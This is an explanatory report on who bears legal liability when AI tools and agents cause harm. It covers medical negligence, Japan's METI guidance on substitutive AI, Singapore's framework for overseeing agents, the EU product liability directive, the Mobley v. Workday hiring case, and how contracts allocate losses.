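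Fear of liability may change how doctors work. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 respondents (32%) worried about their legal position when they overrode the tool. A radiologist who wants to avoid blame can order another scan whenever the AI flags a problem, even if they see nothing wrong. The patient then goes through the worry and an extra test that somebody has to pay for.

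### Could it become negligent not to use AI?

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes failing to use AI in medicine as "not yet negligent", because its use is not yet customary. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports an emerging argument that this could change once particular tools become highly accurate or standard. A doctor who did not use such a tool could then be liable for an error it would have prevented.

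English law already has a way to decide when new technology becomes part of proper care. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice they followed. *Bolitho* (1997) added that the opinion must have a logical basis. Doctors who work without AI therefore could not defend themselves indefinitely just by showing that many colleagues do the same. In *Marriott v West Midlands HA* (1999), the court was willing to question a doctor's failure to refer a patient for available tests when there was a small risk of serious harm.

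Some American scholars go further. Froomkin and colleagues, whom Berz quotes, argued in 2019 that malpractice law will require the use of machines in some areas of diagnosis once they are demonstrably better than people. Microsoft's results on very hard cases make this a practical possibility.

Berz argues that better average performance is not enough to create a duty to use an AI tool. An AI may beat the average doctor but not the specialist treating a particular patient, and a good average can hide poor results for people with rare conditions or from minority groups. Berz would recognise a duty only if regilators have approved the tool, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has endorsed it, and doctors know enough about its purpose, data and limits. A doctor who then refused to use it would need a more specific reason than general unease, for example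 that the patient objected or that the tool was not designed for such a case.

Berz also holds that doctors have a duty to follow a particular recommendation only if they can understand, in medical terms, why the AI made it. This is the most debatable condition. Berz accepts that doctors can rely on a drug without knowing the details of its trials, because they know it met clear standards of safety and effectiveness. If an AI tool passed equally demanding tests on similar patients, it is not obvious why a doctor should be free to ignore it just because the reasons for its recommendation cannot be understood.

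Endorsement would also help a doctor who followed the AI and was wrong. Berz imagines a tool that fails to detect a brain tumour, so the doctor orders no further tests until it is too late. If NICE had recommended the tool, relying on it would normally be reasonable. The doctor could still be negligent if they used it for something it was not designed to do, or ignored symptoms and test results that contradicted it.

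In either situation, professionals are safer if they write down at the time why they accepted or rejected the AI's advice. Sokol recommends giving a reason other than the fact that the system produced the advice. A missing record can count against the person who should have kept it. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), an employer had failed to carry out compulsory noise measurements, so the court viewed the employee's evidence more favourably. Berz thinks courts could treat missing AI records in the same way, particularly where the law requires an organisation to keep them. But in *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), the court refused to draw an adverse conclusion from a missing call log, because nobody had a duty to preserve it.

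## What changes when the AI acts instead of advising?

A court can ask whether a lawyer should have looked up a precedent or a lorry driver should have turned back, because a person made each decision. When software rejects a claim or makes a payment by itself, no person judges the individual case, so a court has no individual judgment to find negligent. METI treats this as a central difficulty for Japanese law, under which negligence traditionally means that a person decided or acted carelessly.

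METI proposes a middle course on liability for substitutive AI. If a court found that nobody was negligent, organisations could avoid liability by automating, but holding them liable for every error would hold software to a higher standard than the law sets for people.

### The cash machine rulings

Cash machines raised a similar problem decades ago, because they pay out without a clerk looking at the customer. METI bases its answer on two rulings by Japan's Supreme Court about withdrawals by people who had no right to the money.

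In the 1993 case, the person had used a genuine bank card and the correct PIN. The Court allowed the bank to rely on a clause excluding its liability, unless there were exceptional circumstances, such as the bank managing PINs poorly. The card's magnetic stripe held the PIN in coded form, and a commercially available card reader could decode it. But decoding took some knowledge of computers, and the Court did not consider the card insecure enough to invalidate the clause.

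In 2003 the Court explained that, to be free of negligence, a bank must take care to prevent unauthorised withdrawals as far as possible in setting up and managing the whole system. This includes telling depositors clearly that machines can pay out their money. A depositor who does not know this has less reason to guard the card and PIN.

METI concludes that when a system works without human involvement, a court should examine how the organisation installed and ran it. The analogy with cash machines has limits, as METI partly acknowledges. The cash machine rulings applied a rule about payments to the wrong person, not the general law on compensation for harm. A cash machine also applies a fixed test and works as designed even when a thief enters the right PIN, whereas an AI that misreads a file has itself made a mistake, perhaps one that nobody thought to test for.

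### Two conditions and a different duty

This treatment applies only if the supplier provided the AI to replace human judgment and two conditions hold. An organisation cannot qualify just by calling its tool substitutive.

The first condition is necessity, which means that leaving the judgment to the AI must bring benefits that would be hard to achieve if a person judged each case, for example because there are too many cases or the work continues overnight. If staff could reasonably check the outputs, they may have a duty to do so.

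The AI must also be accurate and safe enough, which METI judges mainly by whether it does the job at least as well as a reasonable person would. Compliance with regulations or industry standards helps to show this, as does widespread use. The organisation may also need to test the AI in its own working conditions, which can differ from the supplier's test conditions. If the AI is weaker than a person at part of the work, the organisation can add human checks or another system for that part, provided that the whole process reaches the required level.

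When both conditions hold, the user organisation has a duty to build a sound process and run it properly. Building it includes deciding whether the work suits automation, choosing a good enough AI and adding people where they are needed. Running it includes checking whether updates or further training have made the AI less accurate. An organisation that does all this does not have to find and correct every wrong output. With supportive AI, the organisation is instead responsible for how carefully a person made the final decision.

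### The blade in the bag

METI applies the rule to an invented company that inspects goods for manufacturers, using an X-ray machine and an AI that recognises foreign objects. For a bag manufacturer, the company adjusted the AI to detect about 98% of objects of 1 mm or larger under specified conditions. The AI examines every image first and sends the uncertain ones to human inspectors. This process is more accurate than inspection by people alone and takes about half the time.

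For three years the company missed nothing serious, and customers complained only a few times about scraps of paper or fabric. In the fourth year, a 2 cm box cutter blade got through and injured a woman who had bought the bag. The AI should have been able to detect a blade of this size, but part of the bag had hidden it.

METI thinks this AI would very probably count as substitutive. It can process large volumes quickly, and the human standard is not especially demanding. In a 2014 case, the Tokyo District Court considered a contractor whose employee had checked bags for metal on an X-ray screen. The parties had not agreed on how accurate the inspection should be. The court held that the contractor had to work at the level at which a person of average attentiveness would typically detect most metal objects, but did not have to find every one.

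The missed blade does not prove negligence, because an AI with a 98% detection rate would miss one in 50 detectable objects on average. A court would ask whether the company had chosen sensibly which images people should review, and whether those people were experienced. It would also ask whether the company had checked the AI for declining accuracy and used earlier mistakes to improve it. Records of images, AI judgments and human reviews would help the company answer these questions.

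Such questions could reveal a weakness in the design. Inspectors saw only the images the AI was uncertain about, so if it confidently cleared a bag with a blade in it, no inspector would look. The company could measure how often this happens by having inspectors examine a random sample of cleared images, including some with known objects inserted.

Even if the inspection company was not negligent, the injured woman could claim compensation from the bag's manufacturer under the Product Liability Act, because the bag was defective. Someone harmed by an automated service may have no manufacturer to claim from. A member of METI's study group also warned against generalising from the case, because the inspection company was responsible only for the work it had agreed to do, to a standard that was not particularly high.

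### Is a reasonable person the right benchmark?

The inspection company could point to a court ruling on how well people must inspect bags. Most offices have no such ruling, and many have never measured how often their staff make mistakes. An agency that wants to automate benefit decisions would probably supply the accuracy estimates for both its staff and the AI, and a low estimate for staff would help its case. Before switching, it should have staff and the AI decide the same sample of cases and have someone independent mark the results. Overworked staff who skip documents should not lower the benchmark, because the law compares the AI with a reasonable person.

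METI expects the benchmark to rise as reliable AI systems spread. Courts may then compare an AI with other systems of the same type, and an organisation may have a duty to choose the better of those available. An AI that was good enough when an organisation bought it could therefore become inadequate, even if the system itself has not changed.

When it is hard to compare the AI with a person, METI suggests weighing the AI's benefits, such as greater efficiency, against the likelihood and severity of harm. It excludes cases that could involve serious harm, such as injury or death. People could still object to this approach because the organisation using the AI may receive most of the savings while others bear the risk.

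Berz's warning about averages applies to this benchmark too. Suppose 1,000 bags contain metal, 900 of them plain and 100 with a metal frame. Human inspectors find 93% of the objects in both types. The AI finds 98% in plain bags but only 70% in framed ones:

| | Found by inspectors | Found by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 900 plain bags | 837 | 882 |
| 100 framed bags | 93 | 70 |
| All 1,000 bags | 930 | 952 |

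The AI is better overall, yet it misses 30 objects in framed bags where people would miss seven. METI's standard is whether the overall process matches human work, which leaves some room for averaging. But METI suggests adding people or other safeguards where the AI performs worse, so the company should have inspectors check the framed bags.

The same reasoning should apply even more strongly when accuracy differs between groups of people. Anyone might buy a framed bag, but if an AI misjudges applications from people with a rare illness, the same group suffers each time. An agency should therefore compare the AI's accuracy with its staff's for each group it can identify, and keep staff deciding the cases where the AI does worse.

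### Does the rule reward removing people?

If a human inspector had carelessly approved the X-ray image of the blade, the company would probably be liable as the inspector's employer. If the AI had cleared the same image within a sound process, the company might owe nothing. An organisation could conclude that removing human reviewers reduces its liability for negligence.

The necessity condition is meant to prevent this, but it may have little effect because METI accepts faster processing and shorter waiting times as reasons to rely on AI, and almost any busy office could give those reasons. The accuracy condition is the stronger safeguard, because an organisation that removes reviewers who were catching many errors may no longer reach the human standard.

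Removing a reviewer can reduce errors, since a weak reviewer can introduce more than they correct. A court should therefore compare the total errors measured before and after the change. If total errors fell, the organisation had a good reason to remove the reviewer. If errors rose and only the organisation's costs fell, the court should be reluctant to treat the AI as substitutive.

### AI agents

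An AI agent plans and carries out steps towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment system. In METI's example, an agent handles most of the customer support for a company that sells online courses. A customer asks whether a public subsidy covers a course. According to the company's records, it does not, but the agent finds web pages suggesting that the subsidy applies widely. It tells the customer that the course qualifies and recommends considering it. The customer enrols and then learns that there is no subsidy.

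METI thinks the agent could be either substitutive or supportive. Its quick answers at night and on holidays are a reason to rely on it, but the law expects businesses to take particular care with information that affects whether consumers buy. A court would therefore ask whether the company had designed the agent to answer subsidy questions accurately and, if the agent could not, whether the company sent those questions to an employee. Telling customers clearly that an AI is answering and may be wrong could help the company's defence. If the agent was too inaccurate to be substitutive, the company might be negligent for having too few staff to check its answers.

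METI says less about agents than about inspection because methods for assessing agents' risks are still developing. Agents differ from AI that only advises partly because their errors accumulate over many steps. If an agent takes 12 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, about 11% of its tasks will contain at least one error, assuming errors are independent. An organisation therefore has to compare the agent's finished tasks with human work rather than rely on its accuracy at each step.

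Singapore has published more detailed advice on controlling agents. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote the framework, which the digital ministry (MDDI) launched on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the first in the world to guide businesses comprehensively in using agents responsibly. Following it is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The version published in May, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), drew on feedback from more than 60 companies.

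IMDA distinguishes four levels of human involvement. A person may approve every step, approve significant steps while working alongside the agent, approve only critical steps, or just observe and audit the agent's work afterwards.

### Which actions need approval?

Approving every step soon becomes impossible. If an agent handles 400 complaints a day and takes 12 steps for each, it would make 4,800 approval requests. One employee working eight hours without a break would have six seconds for each. IMDA warns that constant requests cause alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because there are so many. A person who approves steps one at a time may also miss a mistake that is visible only when several steps are viewed together.

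IMDA therefore recommends prior approval at selected points:

- **High stakes.** A person approves changes to sensitive data, final decisions in areas such as healthcare or law, and actions that may create liability.
- **Actions that are hard to undo.** Examples are permanent deletion, messages to outsiders and payments.
- **Unusual behaviour.** The agent might try to open a database unrelated to its task, or choose a delivery route twice as long as normal.
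- **Limits chosen by the user.** Someone whose agent shops for them may want to approve any purchase above a certain amount.

These categories still leave room for judgment. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions, but it also gives an example in which only payments above a set amount require approval. A threshold makes sense because an organisation can afford to lose a few small payments.

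Dayos, a company that automates office work, sorted its internal IT requests this way. It scored each type by how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, go to the agent without an engineer's approval, and a reviewer audits a selection of these every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a solution, but an engineer must approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

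A request for approval should be short and make the risk clear. When Tencent's coding agent proposes a complicated command, it explains in plain language what the command will do and whether it will change the original data. IMDA also recommends tracking override rates and response times. If no approver is available, the system should block the action.

### Limits on what the agent can do

An organisation can require fewer approvals if the agent cannot do much damage between them. IMDA advises organisations to give an agent only the tools and data its task requires, and no more authority than the person it acts for. It prefers limits enforced by software to written instructions, which an agent may ignore or lose track of. If an agent should never delete records, the organisation should deny it permission to delete them instead of just telling it not to.

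Limits on data also matter. Google and Singaporean agencies tested agents that filled in applications for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, the agent included personal details the application did not need, sometimes because it treated everything it had received as required.

Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, strictly limits the agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director specifies which employee records the agent may use, the rules for expense claims and the maximum total payment. The agent never receives salary figures or bank details, which stay in a separate secure system. That system blocks any action outside the limits and records the attempt.

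### A refund agent makes a wrong payment

Suppose an online marketplace uses an agent to handle complaints about goods that arrived damaged or not at all. Its mandate is to refund buyers when the marketplace's policy allows it and to charge the refund to the seller. The marketplace sets these controls:

| Control | Rule |
|---|---|
| Permissions | The agent can read orders, messages and delivery records. It can refund only the card that paid for the order. |
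| Spending | It can refund up to £50 per order and £6,000 a day in total. |
| Reversibility | Each refund waits four hours before the money leaves. |
| Prior approval | An employee approves refunds above £50, a buyer's third refund in 90 days, and cases in which the records conflict. |
| Inspection | Each week an employee examines a random sample of refunds and compares the totals for each seller and courier. |

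One Monday, a courier introduces a new code for parcels left with a neighbour, and the agent misreads it as "not delivered". A buyer reports a £40 lamp missing, not knowing that a neighbour has it. The agent checks the complaint against the delivery record, and they seem to match, so it issues a refund at 10 a.m. The money leaves at 2 p.m. The seller, who makes lamps alone at home, has lost both the lamp and the £40.

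The refund did not need approval because the amount was small, the buyer had no earlier refunds and the records appeared consistent. But the agent made the same mistake with other parcels until 4 p.m., when it reached its daily spending limit and could make no further errors. Staff found the cause, and the delay before payment let them cancel the wrong refunds issued since noon. The permissions kept the money from going to a stranger's account, but none of these safeguards protected the seller of the lamp.

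If the seller's contract does not cover such losses, the seller might sue for negligence. No employee misjudged the claim, because none of them saw it. Under METI's approach, a court would first ask whether the marketplace could reasonably leave small refunds to the agent. Suppose it could, because it receives 400 complaints a day and the agent had made fewer wrong refunds than employees in tests.

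The outcome would then depend on how the marketplace built and ran the process. If the courier had announced the new code two weeks earlier and nobody had tested the agent with it, the marketplace would probably have been negligent. IMDA recommends deciding in advance which changes to tools or working conditions require a new review, and a courier's new codes should be among them. If the courier gave no notice and the marketplace found the error the same day, the seller would have a much weaker claim. The marketplace could protect sellers even then by promising in its contracts to reimburse them for the agent's mistakes.

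### Can someone answer for a case they never saw?

The manager who wrote the refund agent's mandate never considered the lamp. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that such a person can still be responsible, because they oversaw the agent before it acted. The paper calls the mandate a "normative agenda". It sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should consider when the rules do not settle a case, and when it must hand a decision back to a person. After the agent acts, the person overseeing it inspects what it did and revises the agenda.

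Inspection matters because a series of reasonable actions can produce a bad result. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It has a good reason for every meeting it declines, such as a full diary. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the people it turns away are students who need supervision. The research leader might have approved each refusal, but would not accept this pattern.

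The argument for responsibility starts from a person's role. A supervisor has a duty to protect students from neglect, and the marketplace's manager has a duty to protect sellers from wrongful charges. When they delegate work to an agent, they carry out that duty by writing, checking and revising its agenda. If such harm occurs, the people affected can therefore demand an explanation, even if the manager did nothing wrong. Baum and colleagues call this duty to give reasons "strict moral answerability". The manager is to blame only if they can neither justify what happened nor offer a good excuse.

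One objection is that a general authorisation is not enough to make the manager answerable. A manager who approves a refund policy has not decided to take £40 from this seller, and could not have foreseen the courier's new code. The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that a person is answerable only if they had the opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against what they did, and the manager had no such opportunity on Monday morning.

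Baum and colleagues reply that the manager had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against this type of harm. A manager who sets a spending limit or delays payments is already responding to the reasons against charging sellers wrongly. This is also why a manager cannot escape responsibility by writing a vague mandate. If they told the agent only to "resolve complaints fairly", they neglected the opportunity to be more precise, which gives the seller better grounds for blaming them.

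The reply establishes a duty to explain, but not that the manager deserves blame or that the marketplace must pay. Baum and colleagues treat compensation as a separate question, so their account is compatible with METI's rule. If the marketplace built and ran a sound process, the seller may get no money but is still owed an account of what happened. A copy of the refund policy would not explain why the agent refunded this order. For that, the marketplace needs a record of the delivery code the agent read and the rule it applied, though it still owes the seller an answer if that record is missing.

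Advance oversight can also become a formality. A manager can write a long agenda and hold regular inspections without changing anything the agent does. Baum and colleagues concede that their framework makes this easier to detect but does not prevent it. They also limit their account to one person who supervises one or more agents. At the marketplace, one employee may write the refund policy, another may set the spending limits and a third may inspect the results. The account does not yet settle which of them owes the seller an answer.

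## When does the supplier answer for the harm?

Suppose the marketplace bought its refund agent from a software company. The seller of the lamp might try to recover the loss from that company, especially if the marketplace has gone bankrupt. The seller could argue that the supplier was negligent or that its software was a defective product. In some areas, such as hiring, an injured person can also argue that the supplier took over part of its customer's job and so must obey the laws that apply to the customer.

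### The supplier's duty to explain

METI expects suppliers of supportive AI to be liable to outsiders only in limited cases, because a person decides what to do with the output. Japanese courts usually treat that person's decision as the direct cause of the harm, which breaks the legal link between the supplier and the harm.

METI's example is a 2018 ruling by the Fukushima District Court. A driver sued the manufacturers of a car navigation system after following it onto a narrow road, where overgrown trees scratched the car. The court held that the driver should have used their own judgment. A navigation system can hardly show the current state of every road, and the driver is in the best position to see whether a road is safe. The screen and the manual also warned drivers to follow actual road conditions. An official map classed the road as one for light vehicles, so the system had directed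 the driver to a road that vehicles could use.

This reasoning works well for trees that a driver can see. It is weaker when an AI summary omits a hospital stay, because a caseworker cannot see the omission by reading the summary. But the caseworker has the file, so a court would probably still expect them to open it.

Users can only judge an output properly if they know what the AI does badly. Suppliers therefore have a duty to explain the AI's limits, its proper use and the important risks they can reasonably foresee. How much they must explain depends on the danger, how much more they know than the user, and who the user is. In 2002 the Tokyo High Court found that the manufacturer of a blood pump for heart-lung machines had breached such a duty.

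When several companies supply a tool, each should explain the limits of what it provides. In METI's case about the attorney who relied on invented precedents, one company provided a general language model and another built the legal research service. The first should explain the model's limits to the second, which should explain the service's limits to the attorney. If both do so, METI finds it hard to imagine that either would be liable to the client.

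A general warning that AI can make mistakes may not be enough. If a supplier knows that its summarising tool often misses dates in scanned letters, a caseworker needs to know this to check the right pages.

### The duty to design safely

An explanation does not help much if users cannot easily foresee the danger or control the output. A court may then ask whether the supplier should have built in some protection. METI draws on a 2001 Supreme Court case about a company that leased out karaoke equipment. Its customers were very likely to infringe copyright, and the Court held the company liable because it had not checked whether a customer had signed or applied for a licence.

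In METI's case about the advertisement that resembled a celebrity, the supplier had trained its image generator on about a billion public images, with no celebrities' names attached. It had taken steps to stop the tool from reproducing its training images and had received no reports of pictures resembling this person. METI contrasts this with a supplier that trains a model on named photographs of celebrities and advertises it for making pictures of them. That supplier could hardly claim it did not foresee such a resemblance.

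The route planner supplier's liability also depends on what it knew. METI thinks the supplier would probably not be liable for the lorry accident, because it had told the haulage company that drivers must check the road. But if it had known that the AI had a strong tendency to choose dangerous roads, it would be liable for failing to change the design.

METI expects more from suppliers of substitutive AI, because no person will correct the output before it causes harm. Suppliers should make the AI as accurate and safe as is reasonably feasible, add safeguards for the errors they expect, and tell users where human involvement is desirable. In the refund case, the supplier could have designed the agent to pass any unfamiliar delivery code to an employee. If it chose not to, it should at least have told the marketplace that the agent would guess.

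### Software as a product in the EU

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) extends product liability, which does not depend on negligence, to software. It covers stand-alone programs, software that customers use over the internet, and AI systems (Pliauskaite, *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, 2024). Free and open-source software is exempt unless somebody supplies it commercially.

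A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court considers the instructions, the foreseeable uses, the needs of the intended users and the product's ability to keep learning after sale. A supplier that still controls its software through updates can be liable for defects that arise later. But software is not defective just because a better version exists.

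The directive also differs from the Fukushima ruling. If a defect and somebody else's conduct both contributed to the harm, the manufacturer's liability to the injured person does not shrink. A hospital's careless use of a defective diagnostic tool would therefore not reduce what the supplier owed the patient.

It is less clear whether wrong advice makes a chatbot defective. The directive's introductory text excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from the meaning of "product". In *Krone* (2021), decided under the previous directive, a newspaper column had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and was injured, but the CJEU held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A chatbot's supplier could argue that the chatbot's answers are information too. The injured person could reply that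 software produced the answer, and that software is now a product.

The directive compensates only natural persons, and only for certain kinds of harm:

| What happens | Can the person claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A defective diagnostic tool misses a brain bleed and the patient is disabled | Yes |
| A defective assistant deletes someone's private photographs | Yes, for the destroyed data |
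| A defective assistant deletes a company's customer records | No, because the claimant is a company and the data are professional |
| A scoring tool wrongly causes a lender to refuse a loan | No, if the loss is only financial |
| A screening tool discriminates against a job applicant | Not for the discrimination itself |
| A chatbot reveals someone's medical history | Not for the loss of privacy itself |

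Medically recognised psychological injury counts as harm, so a person who became ill after one of these last three events might have a claim. The £40 refund would not qualify. The directive therefore matters to hospitals and makers of machines, but it does little for most people harmed by an office decision about money, work or benefits.

### Proving a defect inside a complex system

An injured person must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is hard when the supplier has all the technical records. Under the directive, a person who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the supplier to disclose evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. Courts can also require the supplier to present the evidence in an understandable form, which may mean compiling it specially, according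 to the law firm Reed Smith's guide *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

The court presumes that a product was defective if the supplier fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The court also presumes that a defect caused the damage if the defect has been shown and such defects typically cause damage of that kind.

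Even with disclosure, technical complexity may make proof excessively difficult. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Suppose a patient sues the supplier of a tool that missed a brain bleed, and nobody can work out why it did. The patient had earlier surgery, and the supplier's test results show that the tool misses brain bleeds far more often in such patients. A court might then presume a defect. The supplier could rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the hospital had uploaded the wrong patient's scan.

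### When the new rules apply

The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but a correction made the start a day earlier. A program sold in November 2026 generally stays under the old rules, but a substantial later change to it, for example through an update, can count as a new release.

All 27 member states had to pass national laws by 9 December. According to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished as of August. Twelve others had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands the furthest along. Seven more, including France and Ireland, had taken first steps. Reed Smith knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. More countries may have finished since then.

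Delay matters because an EU directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. In a country that has not yet adopted the new law, an injured person has to sue the supplier under the old law, although courts must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can.

National rules will also differ somewhat. Suppliers can normally defend themselves by proving that science could not have revealed the defect when they released the product, but Finland will continue to exclude this defence. The Finnish and Swedish drafts may also make it easier to show that proof is excessively difficult, though Reed Smith doubts whether the directive allows this.

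In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law for claims based on fault, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people whose losses the product rules do not cover. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A person wrongly refused a loan therefore has to rely on data protection law and ordinary national liability rules.

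In Japan, where product liability covers only physical goods, a patient injured by a diagnostic program built into a scanner can sue the scanner's manufacturer for a defect. If the hospital downloads the same program separately, the patient has to prove negligence. In the EU, both versions now count as products.

### Workday and the job of hiring

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday. Every application failed. He submitted one at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. The speed suggests that software rejected him, but it doesn't show whether the software used AI or a simple rule set by the employer.

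Mobley sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday argued that it was a software vendor and that the federal laws he relied on did not apply to it. Those laws cover employers, their agents and employment agencies. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Workday was not an employment agency on the facts alleged, but could be an agent of the employers.

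Lin reasoned that employers cannot escape these laws by delegating hiring. Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had delegated their "traditional function of rejecting candidates or advancing them to the interview stage", according to the ruling, as quoted by the law firm Proskauer. According to Epstein Becker Green, Lin had asked the parties before a hearing whether anyone would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold software that rejected every graduate of historically Black colleges. If the law did not cover vendors, the vendor would not be liable, and an employer unaware of the filter would not have intended to discriminate.

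Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not alleged facts showing that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. The case continues on disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. At this stage a judge must accept the factual allegations as true, and no court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated or that the company acted as an agent.

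The case has since grown. Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (May 2025) let the plaintiffs invite other applicants over 40 to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 did. On 22 June 2026, she allowed claims under California law even for applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. She also kept a claim that the software treats employment gaps as signs of disability, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday denies the allegations. In July, Lin refused to let it appeal immediately on the age claims (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

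On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the group bringing age claims and to reject wider group claims that could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday argues that each employer chooses which features to switch on and that recruiters make the decisions, so a court could judge its role only job by job. It also argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined that group.

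Workday adds that the plaintiffs described the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. A rejection alone therefore does not prove that the AI was involved. But most applicants for most jobs are unsuccessful anyway, so the matching results do not rule out harm from the AI. A fair test would compare how often similar older and younger applicants advanced, with and without the feature. The hearing on both requests is due on 9 March 2027.

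If Mobley wins his agency argument, a supplier's duties could depend on how its customers use the software, as credit agencies' duties do since the SCHUFA ruling. But the argument relies on American employment law, which expressly covers agents. A win would not automatically make the supplier of a tool for benefits decisions responsible in the same way.

### How contracts move the loss

The supplier and the user organisation can agree in advance which of them will bear a loss. A disclaimer excludes certain promises or claims, and a cap limits how much one party can recover from the other. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's losses, for example if an outsider sues that party. A use restriction bars some uses, and a user organisation that breaks it may lose its other protections.

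A member of METI's study group observed that in a case like the lorry accident, the contract usually limits the supplier's liability to intentional harm or gross negligence. Indemnities can also be narrow. In 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over what its Copilot tools produced, provided they used the built-in safeguards. That promise would not cover a claim against an agency that had wrongly refused a grant.

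Suppose a hospital pays £300,000 to a patient after a diagnostic tool missed a brain bleed, and the tool's supplier was partly at fault. The contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees, £40,000, so the hospital bears at least £260,000.

The cap does not bind the patient, who never agreed to it. The patient can sue the supplier directly for negligence or a defect and claim more than £40,000. The EU directive forbids contract terms that limit a manufacturer's liability towards the injured person. In Japan, when a supplier and a user organisation jointly cause damage, the victim can demand the full amount from either.

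The hospital may still end up paying if it had agreed to indemnify the supplier, because the supplier could pay the patient and then claim the money from the hospital. A contract between two companies can therefore determine who bears the final cost, although it cannot stop an outsider from suing. However, an indemnity has little value if the party that gave it has no money or insurance.

A contract can indirectly affect an outsider's claim. If its terms clearly state that a tool misses small bleeds and that a radiologist must read every scan, the supplier can use them to show that it met its duty to explain.

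### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to both suppliers and user organisations. If someone claims that an AI harmed them, a defendant who developed, modified or used it may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Connecticut's SB 5 is narrower. Since 1 October 2026, it has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

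AB 316 does not make suppliers liable for everything their AI does. The injured person still has to establish a legal claim, and defendants can use any other defence. They can present evidence about what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and how much others were at fault.

In the refund case, a supplier in California could not defend itself by saying that the agent decided on its own to refund the £40. It could argue that it could not have foreseen the courier's new code, or that the marketplace ignored an instruction to test such changes. The marketplace could answer that the supplier should have designed the agent to stop when it met an unknown code. The court would then compare what the two companies did, which is probably the main benefit of the law.

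"The AI acted by itself" is not a defence, but "nobody could have predicted this output" may be evidence about foreseeability. The two may be hard to separate, because a supplier could use the second argument to make much the same point as the first. Courts could limit this by asking whether the supplier should have foreseen the general type of error, rather than the exact output. For example, a supplier may not know which delivery code its agent will misread, but it can expect some codes to change.

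### Who has the evidence?

These arguments depend on records that the parties may not have. Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that has to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Its systems may log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, full prompt, retrieved documents, settings or thresholds that shaped the result. The supplier may also have changed the model since then, so running the same case again may give a different answer.

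The Workday case shows that plaintiffs can fail to get evidence even in court. The plaintiffs asked for the results of Workday's bias tests and for data on people who had applied for jobs with its customers. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests on 29 May 2026. The test data were privileged because Workday's lawyers had selected them and used the results to give legal advice. The applicant data belonged to the customers, and Workday had no legal right to demand them, although some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday.

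Beeler ordered Workday to hand over demographic records about its workforce. Workday uses the same AI tools for its own hiring, so these records could show whether it knew of possible disparities.

The law firm advises companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing so that the results stay privileged. A user organisation therefore has a reason to get test results before it buys, in a form it can show to a regulator or a court. Otherwise it could have to defend a tool whose weaknesses only the supplier knows.

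An agency buying the summarising service for disability appeals should try to secure the following in the contract:

| What to secure | Why the agency needs it |
|---|---|
| Results of tests on files like its own, with errors counted separately for different groups | To judge whether the tool is good enough, and to show later that it checked |
| A written list of known limits and of uses the supplier forbids | To train reviewers and avoid losing contractual protection |
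| Notice before the model changes, and the right to test the new version first | To discover new errors before they affect appeals |
| A record for each summary of the model version, prompt, settings and pages retrieved | To explain a particular decision |
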